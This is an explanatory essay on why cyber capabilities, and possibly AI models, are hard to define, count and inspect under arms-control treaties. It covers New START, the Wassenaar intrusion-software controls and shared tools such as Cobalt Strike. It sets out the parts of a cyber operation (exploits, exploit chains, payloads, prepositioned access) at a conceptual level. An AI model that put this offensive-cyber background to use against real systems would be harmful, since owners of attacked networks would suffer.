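# Why cyber capabilities resist counting, inspection and numerical limits, and whether AI models do too

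## Numerical limits, cyber capabilities and AI models: the basics

Arms control treaties with numerical limits define a type of weapon, set a maximum number, and give each party a way to check the other's figures (verification). Beginning in the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) limited their long-range nuclear weapons through a series of such treaties.

Cyber capabilities are the means by which states and others break into computer systems to spy on them, disrupt them or damage them. No comparable treaty caps them. Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace*, still discuss proposals that might lead to binding treaties, and they note that it is unclear how to measure or compare cyber tools and the damage they could do. Similar doubts apply to artificial intelligence (AI). Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and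 Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that states might agree on rules for AI and then find that they have no good way to verify compliance.

### How New START worked

The last of the US-Russian treaties, New START, shows the procedure in its most developed form. The two countries signed it in April 2010, and it entered into force in February 2011. Its text, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, gave each side seven years to come down to three ceilings:

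- 700 deployed delivery vehicles, meaning land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers;
- 1,550 warheads on those delivery vehicles;
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not.

The ceiling of 800 prevented either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could fill at short notice.

A numerical limit in a treaty needs a counting rule, which defines one unit of the limited item. New START counted each reentry vehicle on a deployed missile as one warhead, even if the vehicle carried a conventional explosive. A reentry vehicle is the part that protects a warhead on its way back through the atmosphere. The 1991 START treaty instead assigned every missile of a given type a fixed number of warheads, whatever the individual missile carried.

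The negotiators kept a fixed count of one warhead for each bomber. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts a bomber's real maximum load at 16 to 20, so fifty bombers counted as 50 warheads toward the limit of 1,550 but could carry 800 to 1,000. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written for the Senate, explains that neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day. Counting the weapons on board would therefore have given zero, although crews could have loaded weapons from stores on or near the air bases. The negotiators settled on one per bomber because bombers are slow and therefore poorly suited to a surprise first strike.

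Each side then formally declared what it held and where. These declarations went into a database that the parties updated every six months, and they sent individual notices in between. When a crew took a missile out of its silo for maintenance, for instance, the missile no longer counted as "deployed", and its owner had five days to report the change. An owner also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, which helped the other side track it by satellite. Every missile and heavy bomber carried a unique identifier, like a serial number, which its owner could not change after declaring it. The United States planned to use tail numbers as the identifiers for its bombers.

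Satellites cannot see how many warheads sit under the nose of a missile, so the treaty also allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, an inspection of a missile base ran as follows:

1. The inspecting side gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team of up to ten people would arrive. It did not yet have to name the base.
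2. Within four hours of landing, the team named the base. One hour later at most, the hosts had to stop moving missiles off it, along with any container or closed vehicle large enough to hold one.
3. The hosts had 24 hours to bring the team to the base, where they handed over a written statement of how many reentry vehicles sat on each deployed missile.
4. The team leader picked one missile. The hosts prepared its front section for viewing and could put covers over the reentry vehicles to hide their design.
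5. Each inspector had up to 15 minutes, at a distance of no more than five metres, to count the covered shapes and compare the total with the declaration.

None of this is in force today. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the United States soon revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, and verification stopped, as Reinhold and Reuter recount. In September 2025 Russia proposed that both sides keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty expired. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association, and New START expired on 5 February 2026.

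The two countries have had no treaty limiting their arsenals since then. A few Cold War agreements survive, but Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* points out that these help prevent miscalculation and do not limit weapons. When the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they promised dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no concrete arms control agreement, Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. President Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. AP's *Nuclear Arms and Ending Wars in Iran and Ukraine Top the Agenda* explains that China has little reason to agree because it has somewhat more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000.

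Nothing in this history suggests that the counting failed. Baker reviewed the inspection systems under New START and its two closest predecessors and found no known major failure. The systems detected all of the few known attempts at serious violation. Undiscovered violations would not appear in this record, but it is still much better than the record of weaker verification systems.

### Five requirements

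Missiles and bombers suited this procedure because the parties could define, locate, count and measure them, and could rely on them to stay the same between declaration and inspection.

The definition did not have to be general. New START never defines "strategic offensive arms", although they are its subject. Instead, the parties listed existing types by name, such as the American Minuteman III and Trident II, and defined each class of weapon so that it would also cover modernised replacements. They needed an inspector and a host looking at the same object to agree on whether it counted.

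Finding missiles depended partly on rules about where they could be and partly on their size. Silo launchers had to be at declared missile bases. A missile outside its launcher could be only at certain kinds of facility, or in transit between them for no more than 30 days. Inspectors could ignore any shed or truck too small to hold a missile or its first stage, which made it practical to search a large base. But searching declared places is not enough. According to Baker, the older international system for checking that states were not secretly building nuclear weapons focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

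Items can be counted only if they come in separate units. It also helps if an outsider can count them without learning much else. The covers on the reentry vehicles let inspectors count the vehicles without seeing their design.

Inspectors could measure a missile's length and diameter to confirm that it was the type its owner had declared. Measurement also had a more fundamental role, because a numerical ceiling makes sense only if one unit is worth roughly as much as another. Nuclear warheads can be compared by yield, the energy that the explosion releases. New START did not limit yield, and its bomber rule shows that negotiators can accept a rather crude equivalence, but they knew what they were treating as equivalent and roughly how inaccurate the comparison was.

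Missiles and launchers also stay the same long enough to be inspected. Once inspectors named a base, the hosts had up to an hour before they had to freeze movements. That delay was tolerable because little can happen to a missile in an hour. Under the 1991 treaty, reloading a silo in less than 12 hours counted as "rapid". Converting a launcher to another use took longer still, required 30 days' notice, and left physical differences that inspectors could return to check.

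The sections that follow cover the evidence on whether cyber capabilities and AI models meet these five requirements. Both first have to be broken down into their parts.

### The parts of a cyber operation

Suppose a military intelligence service wants to be able to cut the electricity in a foreign city. It starts by looking for a vulnerability, a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker can use to break the system's security. For example, the electricity company's remote-access program might accept a malformed message that it should reject. If nobody has publicly released a fix for the flaw, specialists call it a zero-day, and they use the same word for an exploit that depends on such a flaw. Someone else, such as a rival service or the software's maker, may find the same vulnerability independently, which is called a collision.

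To use a flaw it knows about, the service needs an exploit, which is code or a technique that takes advantage of the vulnerability. One exploit is often not enough. Taking full control of a modern phone, for instance, can require an exploit chain, which is several exploits used in sequence. A service that cannot write its own exploits may be able to buy them from an exploit broker, a firm that buys them from their finders and resells them. Commercial surveillance vendors sell governments finished spyware together with the exploits that install it.

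The exploit then has to reach its target. It can arrive through an email attachment, a web page the victim visits, a direct connection over the internet or an infected memory stick. Some operations need no exploit, because the attacker can log in with a stolen password.

If delivery succeeds, the attacker has access, meaning a foothold on one machine. Moving from there through the network to the computers that control the substations can take much longer than the break-in itself. The attacker may also stop at the foothold and keep it for a future crisis. A foothold kept in an adversary's network for possible later use is called prepositioned access.

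The payload is the code that produces the intended effect once the attacker is inside. In this example, it sends the commands that open the circuit breakers. A different payload, delivered through the same access, could copy the company's files without cutting the power. An outsider who found only the foothold therefore could not be sure whether it was meant for espionage or sabotage.

Throughout the operation, the attackers communicate with their code through control servers, which pass instructions in and stolen data out. Attackers commonly rent these machines or hijack them from uninvolved owners, often in third countries. The operation also involves operators who run the intrusion, developers who maintain the code, and engineers who know how that particular grid works. Without these people, the service may be able to enter the network but not know which breaker to open.

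Many of these parts are dual-use, meaning they serve civilian or defensive purposes as well as offensive ones. A security team testing its own company's network looks for the same flaws as an intruder and may use the same software.

For missiles, New START's negotiators could use one physical component, the reentry vehicle, to represent the weapon. A cyber capability, by contrast, is made up of knowledge, files, access to someone else's network, borrowed computers and trained staff. Specialists disagree about which of these belong to a "cyber weapon", and about whether the term is useful.

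### AI models

AI models are relevant because they can do some of this work, such as searching code for vulnerabilities or writing exploits, and because states might want to limit the models themselves. These are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply.

A developer makes such a model by training it. The training software gives the model a passage of text, has it predict what comes next, compares the prediction with the actual continuation, and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve its predictions. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and do tasks such as programming.

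Training at the largest scale requires thousands of highly specialised chips, and Baker considers verification most promising at this stage. He examines a scheme in which mechanisms built onto the chips would help inspectors check how their owners use them. There would again be something physical to declare and inspect, but counting chips does not show how many models exist or what they can do.

Training produces weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which are stored as files. They can be copied exactly, so a copy works as well as the original. Most leading developers keep their weights on their own computers and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and have no practical way to recall the copies once people have them.

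The weights do nothing until somebody loads them onto suitable chips and gives the model an input. The model then produces its answer piece by piece. Running a single copy takes far less computing power than training did, so an organisation that could never have trained the model may well be able to run it. An organisation can use the same files to run one copy or many thousands, depending on how many chips are available.

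On its own, a language model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task. When the model writes a command, the harness runs it on a computer and returns the result, and the model generates the next step. Repeating this loop lets a model work through a long task, such as probing a test network for weaknesses. People usually call the combination of model and harness an AI agent. Anyone with access to the model can write a new harness without changing the model's weights.

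To find out what a model can do, an evaluator therefore has to do more than ask it a few questions. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through better prompts, a better harness, a larger computing budget or further training. It matters to any treaty that would limit models by ability. Baker describes, as an illustration and without endorsing it, a rule that would halt the training of a large model once its offensive cyber capabilities reached a set level on an objective benchmark (a standardised test). Before two governments could apply such a rule, they would have to agree on the test and on the harness, computing budget and effort used in taking it.

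## Defining a cyber weapon so that it can be counted

To limit a weapon by number, negotiators have to agree on what belongs to the category and on where one unit ends and the next begins. Both were easy to settle for the reentry vehicles limited by New START. Most definitions of a cyber weapon cover only the category, since they were usually written for another purpose, such as working out which laws of war apply. They do not provide a way to count cyber weapons, which a treaty with a ceiling would need.

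Governments have not agreed on a definition either. The US Department of Defense acknowledged in 2011 that there was no international consensus on what "cyber weapon" means, and Roguski (2021), in *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons*, saw no progress in the following decade. *Confronting cyberconflict*, published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), mentions only one treaty definition in this area, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization's definition of "information war". That definition describes a kind of confrontation between states and doesn't identify anything inspectors could count.

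### The main definitions

*Cyber-Weapons* (Rid and McBurney, 2012) bases its definition on intent. A cyber weapon is computer code that somebody uses, or designs for use, in order to harm living things, structures or systems, or to threaten them with harm. The harm can be physical or mental, or it can consist of stopping something from working properly. The National Security Archive's *cyber weapons* reproduces the full wording.

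This definition is close to what most people mean by the term, but an inspector cannot determine someone's aim by examining a file. A program that wipes hard disks might belong to a saboteur or to a company that clears its old computers before selling them, and the same file would count as a weapon only in the first case. The definition also covers crude tools that flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, if their users want to disrupt or threaten someone. The Register (2012) points out in its account of Rid's argument that such code does not itself harm a system.

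Espionage software falls outside the definition if its owner only wants to copy files, even though the owner could later use the same access to deliver a destructive payload. Brown and Metcalf (2014), in *Easier Said than Done*, call the distinction between espionage and other cyber operations artificial and find it hard to say exactly which actions are espionage. A broader definition, in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, covers applications designed to negatively affect a target's systems or the information in them. It would include a program that secretly alters bank records, but it also depends on the designer's intent.

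Two programs can both qualify as cyber weapons and have little else in common. Rid and McBurney describe a spectrum from generic tools with little destructive potential to highly specific weapons with a great deal. They expect more destructive weapons to require more resources, intelligence and time, and probably to have fewer possible targets. Counting each program as one weapon would give a script that floods websites the same weight as a program tailored to a single power station.

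The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide to how existing law applies to cyber operations, defines cyber weapons by their actual or intended effects. In the definition quoted by Biller and Schmitt (2019) in *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods*, a cyber weapon is a means of warfare used, designed or intended to be used to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. The international lawyers who drafted the manual treated a loss of function as damage if it was permanent or required repair. They could not agree about milder disruption, so a program that froze a country's card payments for a day might or might not count. US military doctrine sets a lower threshold for a "cyber attack", which can be any action that noticeably degrades or disrupts a computer system.

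A program's effects depend on its target as well as its code. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility by making them spin too fast, also spread to more than 100,000 Windows computers and, according to The Register, damaged none of them. Judged by its effects, the program was a weapon at Natanz but harmless on those computers. Inspectors would also have to classify code before anyone had used it. In a chapter of *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (2023), Reinhold and two co-authors argue that comparing code with physical weapons by their effects cannot do this.

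The Tallinn definition can also be too broad, because it covers anything people use to cause damage. Read literally, it would make an ordinary remote-control program a weapon once an attacker had used it to open circuit breakers, even though thousands of engineers might have the same program on their laptops.

Michael Schmitt, who edited the manual, later argued with Jeffrey Biller that code is never a weapon in the legal sense. They surveyed how accepted weapons do harm, from clubs and bullets to radiation and nerve agents, and found that every one causes the harm directly. A mobile phone used to set off a roadside bomb is not a weapon, though the bomb is. Code, in their view, is a set of instructions that the target's own equipment carries out. An intruder who walked into a factory and tampered with the cooling system could ruin the same machinery without bringing a weapon.

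The distinction between weapons and code is less clear than Biller and Schmitt suggest. They accept biological agents as weapons, yet a virus does its harm through the victim's own cells, much as code does through the target's own computer. But if they are right about the law, code would not count toward a treaty's cap on "weapons".

A cyber weapon can be defined by its components, without reference to aims or outcomes. Roguski takes such a definition from a 2016 paper by Trey Herr, a cybersecurity scholar, and Paul Rosenzweig, in which a cyber weapon consists of a propagation method (the means of delivery), exploits and a payload. An inspector who had the code could at least look for these parts. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among states, similarly defines "intrusion software" by what the software does, and Reinhold's dissertation proposes a classification by measurable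 technical features.

Most spyware, however, has all three of Herr's components, since its payload copies data. Much of the ransomware that criminals use to encrypt a victim's files and demand payment also has all three, so Herr's definition would count it as a weapon. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password needs no exploit, and one who types the commands by hand needs no payload. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, as Biller and Schmitt describe it, the intruders took control of parts of the grid's control system in real time, so the definition could exclude the step that cut the power.

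Propagation methods are no better a target for limits, because none is specific to cyber weapons. Roguski contrasts Stuxnet, which an unsuspecting employee carried into Natanz on a memory stick, with the SolarWinds operation, in which the attackers' code reached victims through a software company's own update servers.

Some specialists would rather not use the term "cyber weapon". Roguski notes that Rid himself proposed dropping it in a 2017 book. The British defence ministry and the US Air Force tend to write of "cyber capabilities" instead. ICT4Peace's *How Can Arms Control and Disarmament Contribute to a Secure Cyberspace* (2022) quotes with approval a Swiss government strategy, according to which digital technologies do not in themselves correspond to traditional armaments. In *What does cyber arms control look like?* (2020), Futter considers the tools too varied, specialised and secret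 to control as weapons, and suggests declaring certain targets or actions off limits.

Futter's proposal avoids counting errors only because it involves no counting. A state could keep a promise never to attack hospitals' computers and still build as many tools as it liked. The proposal may well be worth pursuing, but pursuing it means giving up on numerical limits.

### Why a ceiling on copies limits nothing

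Code is only partly intangible. A stored program has a physical form, as a pattern of magnetisation on a disk or of electric charge in a memory chip, and an inspector could hold the disk or the chip. Code is hard to count because the pattern is so easy to copy.

Making another copy of a program costs practically nothing. New START's ceiling of 700 deployed delivery vehicles was a constraint because the 701st would have been expensive and would have required a factory to build. A state limited to ten copies of a program could keep one and make a thousand when it wanted them. It might not need the extra copies, because operators can use a single copy against many targets in turn, and a program such as Stuxnet copies itself onto its victims' machines.

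Every copy is also identical to the original, so it has nothing like a missile's unique identifier. Software can calculate a file's digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that depends on the file's contents, but all copies have the same fingerprint. Inspectors therefore cannot use it to tell whether they have found a second copy or the first one again. If a developer changes one character in the file, the fingerprint changes completely, so the same tool looks like a new item.

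A copy of a cyber weapon also has no fixed location. New START restricted where missiles could be, but the same file can be on a rented server, on a phone and in a safe at once. Reinhold and his co-authors point out that some copies could be in countries outside a cyber arms treaty, and those countries would serve as safe havens. Destroying every copy inspectors find achieves little if one survives elsewhere.

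A meaningful ceiling would have to limit the number of distinct tools, not copies. Negotiators would then have to decide where one tool ends and another begins.

### One arsenal, four totals

Suppose a state knows 12 vulnerabilities. Its developers have combined them into five exploit chains, some of which share a vulnerability. They have also produced 12 payload builds (finished versions of a payload), each of which can be used with any chain. The state's operators have access to nine foreign networks. A software company then patches one of the vulnerabilities, and three of the chains stop working.

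| What counts as one unit | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 12 | 11 |
| Exploit chain | 5 | 2 |
| Pair of one chain and one payload | 60 (5 × 12) | 24 (2 × 12) |
| Network with access | 9 | 9 |

The arsenal has shrunk by 8 per cent, by 60 per cent or not at all, depending on what is counted. The number of networks the state can access stays at nine because its operators are already inside them and, in this example, no longer need the chains that got them in. All three results are correct, but they measure different things. The number of chains indicates how well the state could break into new targets, while the number of networks indicates how many it could act in tomorrow. A neighbour worried about its power grid would also want to know whether the grid was one of the nine.

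The pairs look most like finished weapons, since operators could use each one, but their total is also the easiest to manipulate. If the developers merged the 12 payload builds into one program with 12 settings, the count would fall from 60 to 5 without the state losing any capability. Under a ceiling of 50 pairs, they could delete two payload builds before an inspection and recreate them from the source code afterwards. The total could also jump from 24 back to 60 if one new vulnerability filled the gap in all three broken chains.

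The count also depends on the definition. Suppose that three of the 12 payload builds damage equipment and the other nine only copy files. All 60 original pairs contain an exploit and a payload, so they meet Herr's definition once the operators add a means of delivery. The Tallinn definition covers only the 15 pairs that damage equipment, and Biller and Schmitt's view covers none. Coruna, a real kit of iPhone exploits, raises the same question of what to count as one weapon.

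### What ten specialists said

For *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023) asked experts what stands in the way of an agreement. They held ten online interviews in December 2021 and January 2022 with experts from Germany, the United States and Switzerland, including arms control and cybersecurity researchers and people involved in policy. The researchers chose them based on the experts' publications or their own experience with them, and kept them anonymous.

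The main hurdles, in the researchers' summary, were:

- a lack of political will;
- a lack of definitions;
- a lack of ways to verify compliance;
- the dual-use nature of the tools;
- the many parties involved besides states.

More than half of the interviewees raised the problem of defining a cyber weapon. One doubted that anybody could define or quantify one. Another objected to the word "weapon" for something that is "just a script". A third thought a definition was possible but extremely challenging, because a technical specification hardly shows whether a tool is good or bad. The interview excerpts that Reinhold and colleagues published with the study include another answer, that cyber weapons are not physical systems that anyone could count or weigh.

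Ten interviews can show the range of arguments among specialists, including their disagreement over whether the problem is solvable, but not how common each view is. The sample did not extend to Russia or China. The researchers based their interview guide on obstacles already described in the literature, and in one question they asked interviewees to name the "unsolvable problems", so some agreement between the experts and the literature was to be expected. No second person independently classified the answers to check whether they would be sorted the same way.

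In Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?*, Pleil says that neither controlling cyber weapons nor regulating the technology in any other way will work, and that states should ban certain actions instead. Pleil (2024) adds that investigators can increasingly trace operations to those responsible, which could provide a basis for sanctions. But the opinions of ten interviewees cannot establish that regulating the technology will fail. The ease of copying and the conflicting totals are better evidence that numerical limits will fail, because they do not depend on whom the researchers asked.

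### Chemical and nuclear weapons as precedents

One reply is that earlier weapons looked just as hard to control at first. The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (2018) recalls the Baruch proposal of 1946, in which the United States wanted an international authority to control or regulate the mining, processing and use of uranium. Its supporters thought only such an authority could catch cheats. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal, but over the following decades scientists and engineers developed seismic sensors that could detect underground explosions and satellites that could photograph military deployments. Futter also points out that nuclear arms control did not look easy at the start.

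This history is a good reason not to declare cyber arms control permanently impossible. It is less relevant to the problem of definition, since the main difficulty in 1946 was finding nuclear weapons and the facilities that made them. Negotiators could, however, choose what to limit. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the ocean and outer space, where American leaders thought sensors could verify compliance, but they did not ban underground tests.

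A cyber treaty could also limit a measurable stand-in for the whole capability, as New START did with reentry vehicles, without settling what a cyber weapon is. But the stand-in would have to be something its owner could not easily merge, split or hide. Chains and payloads fail that test. Vulnerabilities and footholds are harder to merge, but an engineer can remember a vulnerability without writing it down, and a foothold is hidden in somebody else's network.

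Chemical weapons are a closer parallel, because many toxic chemicals have civilian uses and the Chemical Weapons Convention separates weapons from civilian chemicals by purpose. Brown and Friedman note that supporters of a cyber convention like to cite the chemical and biological treaties, which are almost as hard to verify, but add that an advanced cyber warfare base could look much like a college dormitory. An expert whom Reinhold and colleagues interviewed said that most military chemical programmes need hundreds or thousands of tonnes of agent and a large infrastructure to produce it and fill munitions, while the cyber equivalent might be one laptop. Chemical inspectors can still look for plants and weigh stocks when they cannot establish an owner's purpose.

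The chemical and biological treaties also ban weapons outright, so their members do not need to decide what counts as a single weapon. A ban on cyber weapons would avoid the counting problem in the same way, though negotiators would still have to specify which code it covered. A numerical limit, such as 50 per side, would also require them to define the unit being counted.

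## Dual-use code and the attempts to regulate it

Even if negotiators agreed on a unit, inspectors would still have to tell the limited item from ordinary software, and much of the code that intruders use is dual-use. Dual use does not always prevent arms control, since states have limited missiles, warships and nuclear material, which all have civilian counterparts. In a 2023 article in the journal *International Organization*, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe tried to explain why dual use blocks agreement on some technologies and not on others.

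### Catching cheats without giving away secrets

Vaynman and Volpe argue that an arms control agreement has to reveal enough for each side to catch the other cheating, but not so much that inspectors learn how to attack the country they are visiting. In their account, two properties of a technology largely determine how severe this trade-off is.

One feature of a dual-use technology is its distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military activity from civilian activity. This depends on what the technology looks like, how its owners develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert a civilian version into a military one. If outsiders cannot tell the difference from a distance, they need closer inspections.

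The other property is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It determines how much an inspection reveals. An enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. States have accepted this partly because nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of the host's forces. Inspectors in a drone factory could learn about many other military and commercial products.

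| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, and satellites since about 1970: the "dead zone" |

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 military technologies on both properties, dividing some by period for a total of 29 cases. They then compared the ratings with the history of negotiations.

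The most informative cases are technologies whose military and civilian versions became easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

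By contrast, talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on banning anti-satellite weapons made little progress in 1978 and 1979. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it, and armed forces and businesses came to depend on satellites for many tasks. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979, so bad relations alone cannot explain why the anti-satellite talks failed.

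Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons in the dead zone throughout 1969–2020, together with drones, motor vehicles and modern biotechnology. The only arms control agreement they found on any technology in this group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They expect military AI to end up in the dead zone too.

The rating for cyber is plausible, but the absence of a cyber treaty is weak evidence for the theory. Cyber weapons never changed category, so we can't compare outcomes before and after a change, and a lack of political will could also explain why there is no treaty. The researchers also knew how the negotiations had ended when they assigned the ratings, although they published their criteria. The missile and satellite cases support the theory better because they show the obstacle appearing or disappearing as the technology changed.

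### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

Governments have tried to write a rule that separates harmful code from useful code. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each member requires its exporters to get a licence for them. The arrangement is voluntary and cannot be enforced. It does not limit what a member's own armed forces hold, so it requires no counting. If drafters struggled to separate the two kinds of code for export controls, an arms treaty would be even harder to write.

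In 2013 the members added intrusion software to the lists, following proposals by France and the United Kingdom. Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) traces the proposals to concerns that repressive governments were using such software to eavesdrop on dissidents and reporters. The digital rights group Access Now names the spyware makers FinFisher and Hacking Team as examples of the drafters' intended targets.

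The text worked in two steps. It defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software also had to do at least one of two things:

- extract data from the device, or modify data on it;
- modify the "standard execution path" of a program so that it runs instructions from outside.

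The text controlled the products used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge ("technology") needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* explains that the drafters wanted to restrict the producers of spyware but not the people who found it on their devices. People involved in the negotiations told the website Just Security that they had not meant to control exploits that security researchers often use for legitimate purposes.

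Even so, the wording covered a good deal of defensive work:

- Penetration testers break into a client's network with permission, to find weaknesses before an attacker does. Their products generate and deliver exploits, as spyware systems do.
- A researcher who reports a flaw to a foreign software maker may have to explain how to exploit it. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software.
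- Researchers fighting a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, share the tools that criminals use to control it. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) describes how the text could seriously hinder such sharing.
- Some researchers write programs that generate exploits automatically, to work out which flaws are most urgent to fix. These programs "generate" intrusion software in the most literal sense.

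Researchers cannot easily do without working exploits. In Engadget's *Weaponizing code* (2015), Sergey Bratus, a Dartmouth computer scientist, compares an exploit to a successful physics experiment because it proves that a vulnerability exists.

*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security Research ... At Risk* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) traces the problem to the phrase about the execution path. Changing what a program does while it runs is an ordinary engineering technique. Microsoft's Detours library lets engineers do this to monitor, debug and repair software, and BlackICE, an early personal firewall, installed itself this way. It is debatable whether Detours also meets the definition's other condition, since its main purpose is not to evade security software. But the drafters clearly chose a technique that both attackers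 and defenders use.

*The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (Bratus, 2015) explains a further difficulty with the word "standard". The drafters wanted a purely technical test that avoided judging anyone's intent, but a program's standard behaviour is whatever its developers meant it to do, and in general nobody can determine that from the code. Even developers sometimes disagree about whether an odd behaviour is a feature or a flaw. A security patch also changes a program's execution path by adding instructions from outside, so the test can't distinguish a repair from an attack.

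Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software that sends data out of a device or network without informed permission. This definition comes closer to what makes spyware objectionable, but an inspector still could not tell from the code whether anyone had given permission. The proposal would work even less well in an arms treaty, because a program that only wipes disks or opens circuit breakers need not send any data out.

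### How the control changed

The European Union adopted the 2013 text word for word in October 2014, with less opposition from industry than the United States later met, according to Mulbry's *Arms Control 2.0* (2021). The US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published its proposal, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, in May 2015. The proposal confirmed much of what researchers had feared. The control would cover penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities, and exporters would need a licence for every destination except Canada.

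The proposal also went beyond the Wassenaar text. The bureau would, by default, refuse a licence for anything with zero-day or rootkit capabilities (a rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine). A penetration tester who wants to imitate a capable attacker may need both.

The bureau had asked in the proposal whether the rule would harm legitimate research and received more than 264 comments, according to Mulbry. The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* recounts that Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote in March 2016 that the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed at that year's Wassenaar meetings.

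The members kept the controls but narrowed them in 2016 and 2017. "Command and control" replaced the broader words "operation" and "communication with". Dechert's *Export Controls* (2017) describes the main exemptions, which cover technology used to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, and software updates that work only with the authorisation of the receiving system's owner or administrator.

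These exemptions depend on purpose and permission. Suppose an engineer writes a working exploit for a phone. The exemption covers her if she explains the exploit to the phone's maker so that the company can fix the flaw, but not if she gives the same explanation to an exploit broker. An official who saw only her notes could not tell which recipient she had in mind.

The United States published its own version in October 2021 and delayed its effective date from January to March 2022. The Federal Register (2021) sets out a new licence requirement and an exception that allows exports to most destinations. The exception depends on the country and the customer, and it does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product against a system without its owner's permission. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) describes the exception as highly fact-specific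 and likely to help with only a narrow subset of exports.

The Wassenaar members decide by consensus, which makes further changes difficult. According to the Stimson Center, Russia's blocking of new list items has become a bigger problem since 2022, and experts doubted that an early 2024 Swiss proposal to control another surveillance tool would pass. China and Israel are not members, though Israeli law automatically adopts the Wassenaar controls.

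The Stimson Center blames part of the trouble on too little consultation with technical experts, and possibly on poor coordination between the American officials who negotiated the text and those who had to apply it. The revised control shows that states can regulate sales of such code. But the revisions added criteria about who receives the code, who gave permission and what the exporter knows, rather than a technical feature that separates attack from defence. A licensing office can question a company on these points and penalise it for lying, whereas arms inspectors would have to question a foreign military, which has no export customer to check and which they cannot fine.

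### Tools that attackers and defenders share

Penetration-testing products show how little an inspector could learn from finding a tool. Cobalt Strike, sold by the American company Fortra, lets testers imitate an intruder who is already inside a network. It places a small program called Beacon on a machine, and Beacon contacts a control server for instructions. Metasploit is a framework with a large library of ready-made exploits. Its main version is free, and the Wassenaar lists exempt software that anyone may obtain and pass on without restriction.

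State hackers use both Cobalt Strike and Metasploit. Microsoft reported in January 2021 that the intruders in the SolarWinds operation had installed customised versions of Cobalt Strike on selected victims' machines. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The security company ESET found in 2018 that Turla, a group that several governments link to another Russian service, had started using Metasploit in the early stages of its intrusions. Generic tools are useful to states because they leave investigators less evidence of who is behind an attack.

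Criminals use pirated copies of Cobalt Strike. When Microsoft and Fortra went to court against these copies in 2023, Microsoft linked ransomware families associated with them to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. According to Europol, in one week in June 2024 investigators notified service providers of 690 internet addresses connected with criminal use of the tool, and the providers took down 593 of them.

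Fortra announced in March 2025 that the unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80 per cent over two years. That is the company's own figure, and attackers can switch to other tools. Microsoft reported in 2022 that state and criminal groups were adopting Sliver, a free framework that a security firm wrote for testers.

These figures show that attackers and defenders both use Cobalt Strike, but not what share of its use is malicious, because investigators mostly see the attacks. A military that tests its own networks has good reason to hold hundreds of copies, so finding them at a base would not prove a violation. An inspection that found no copies would not prove compliance either, because the staff could download Metasploit after the inspectors left.

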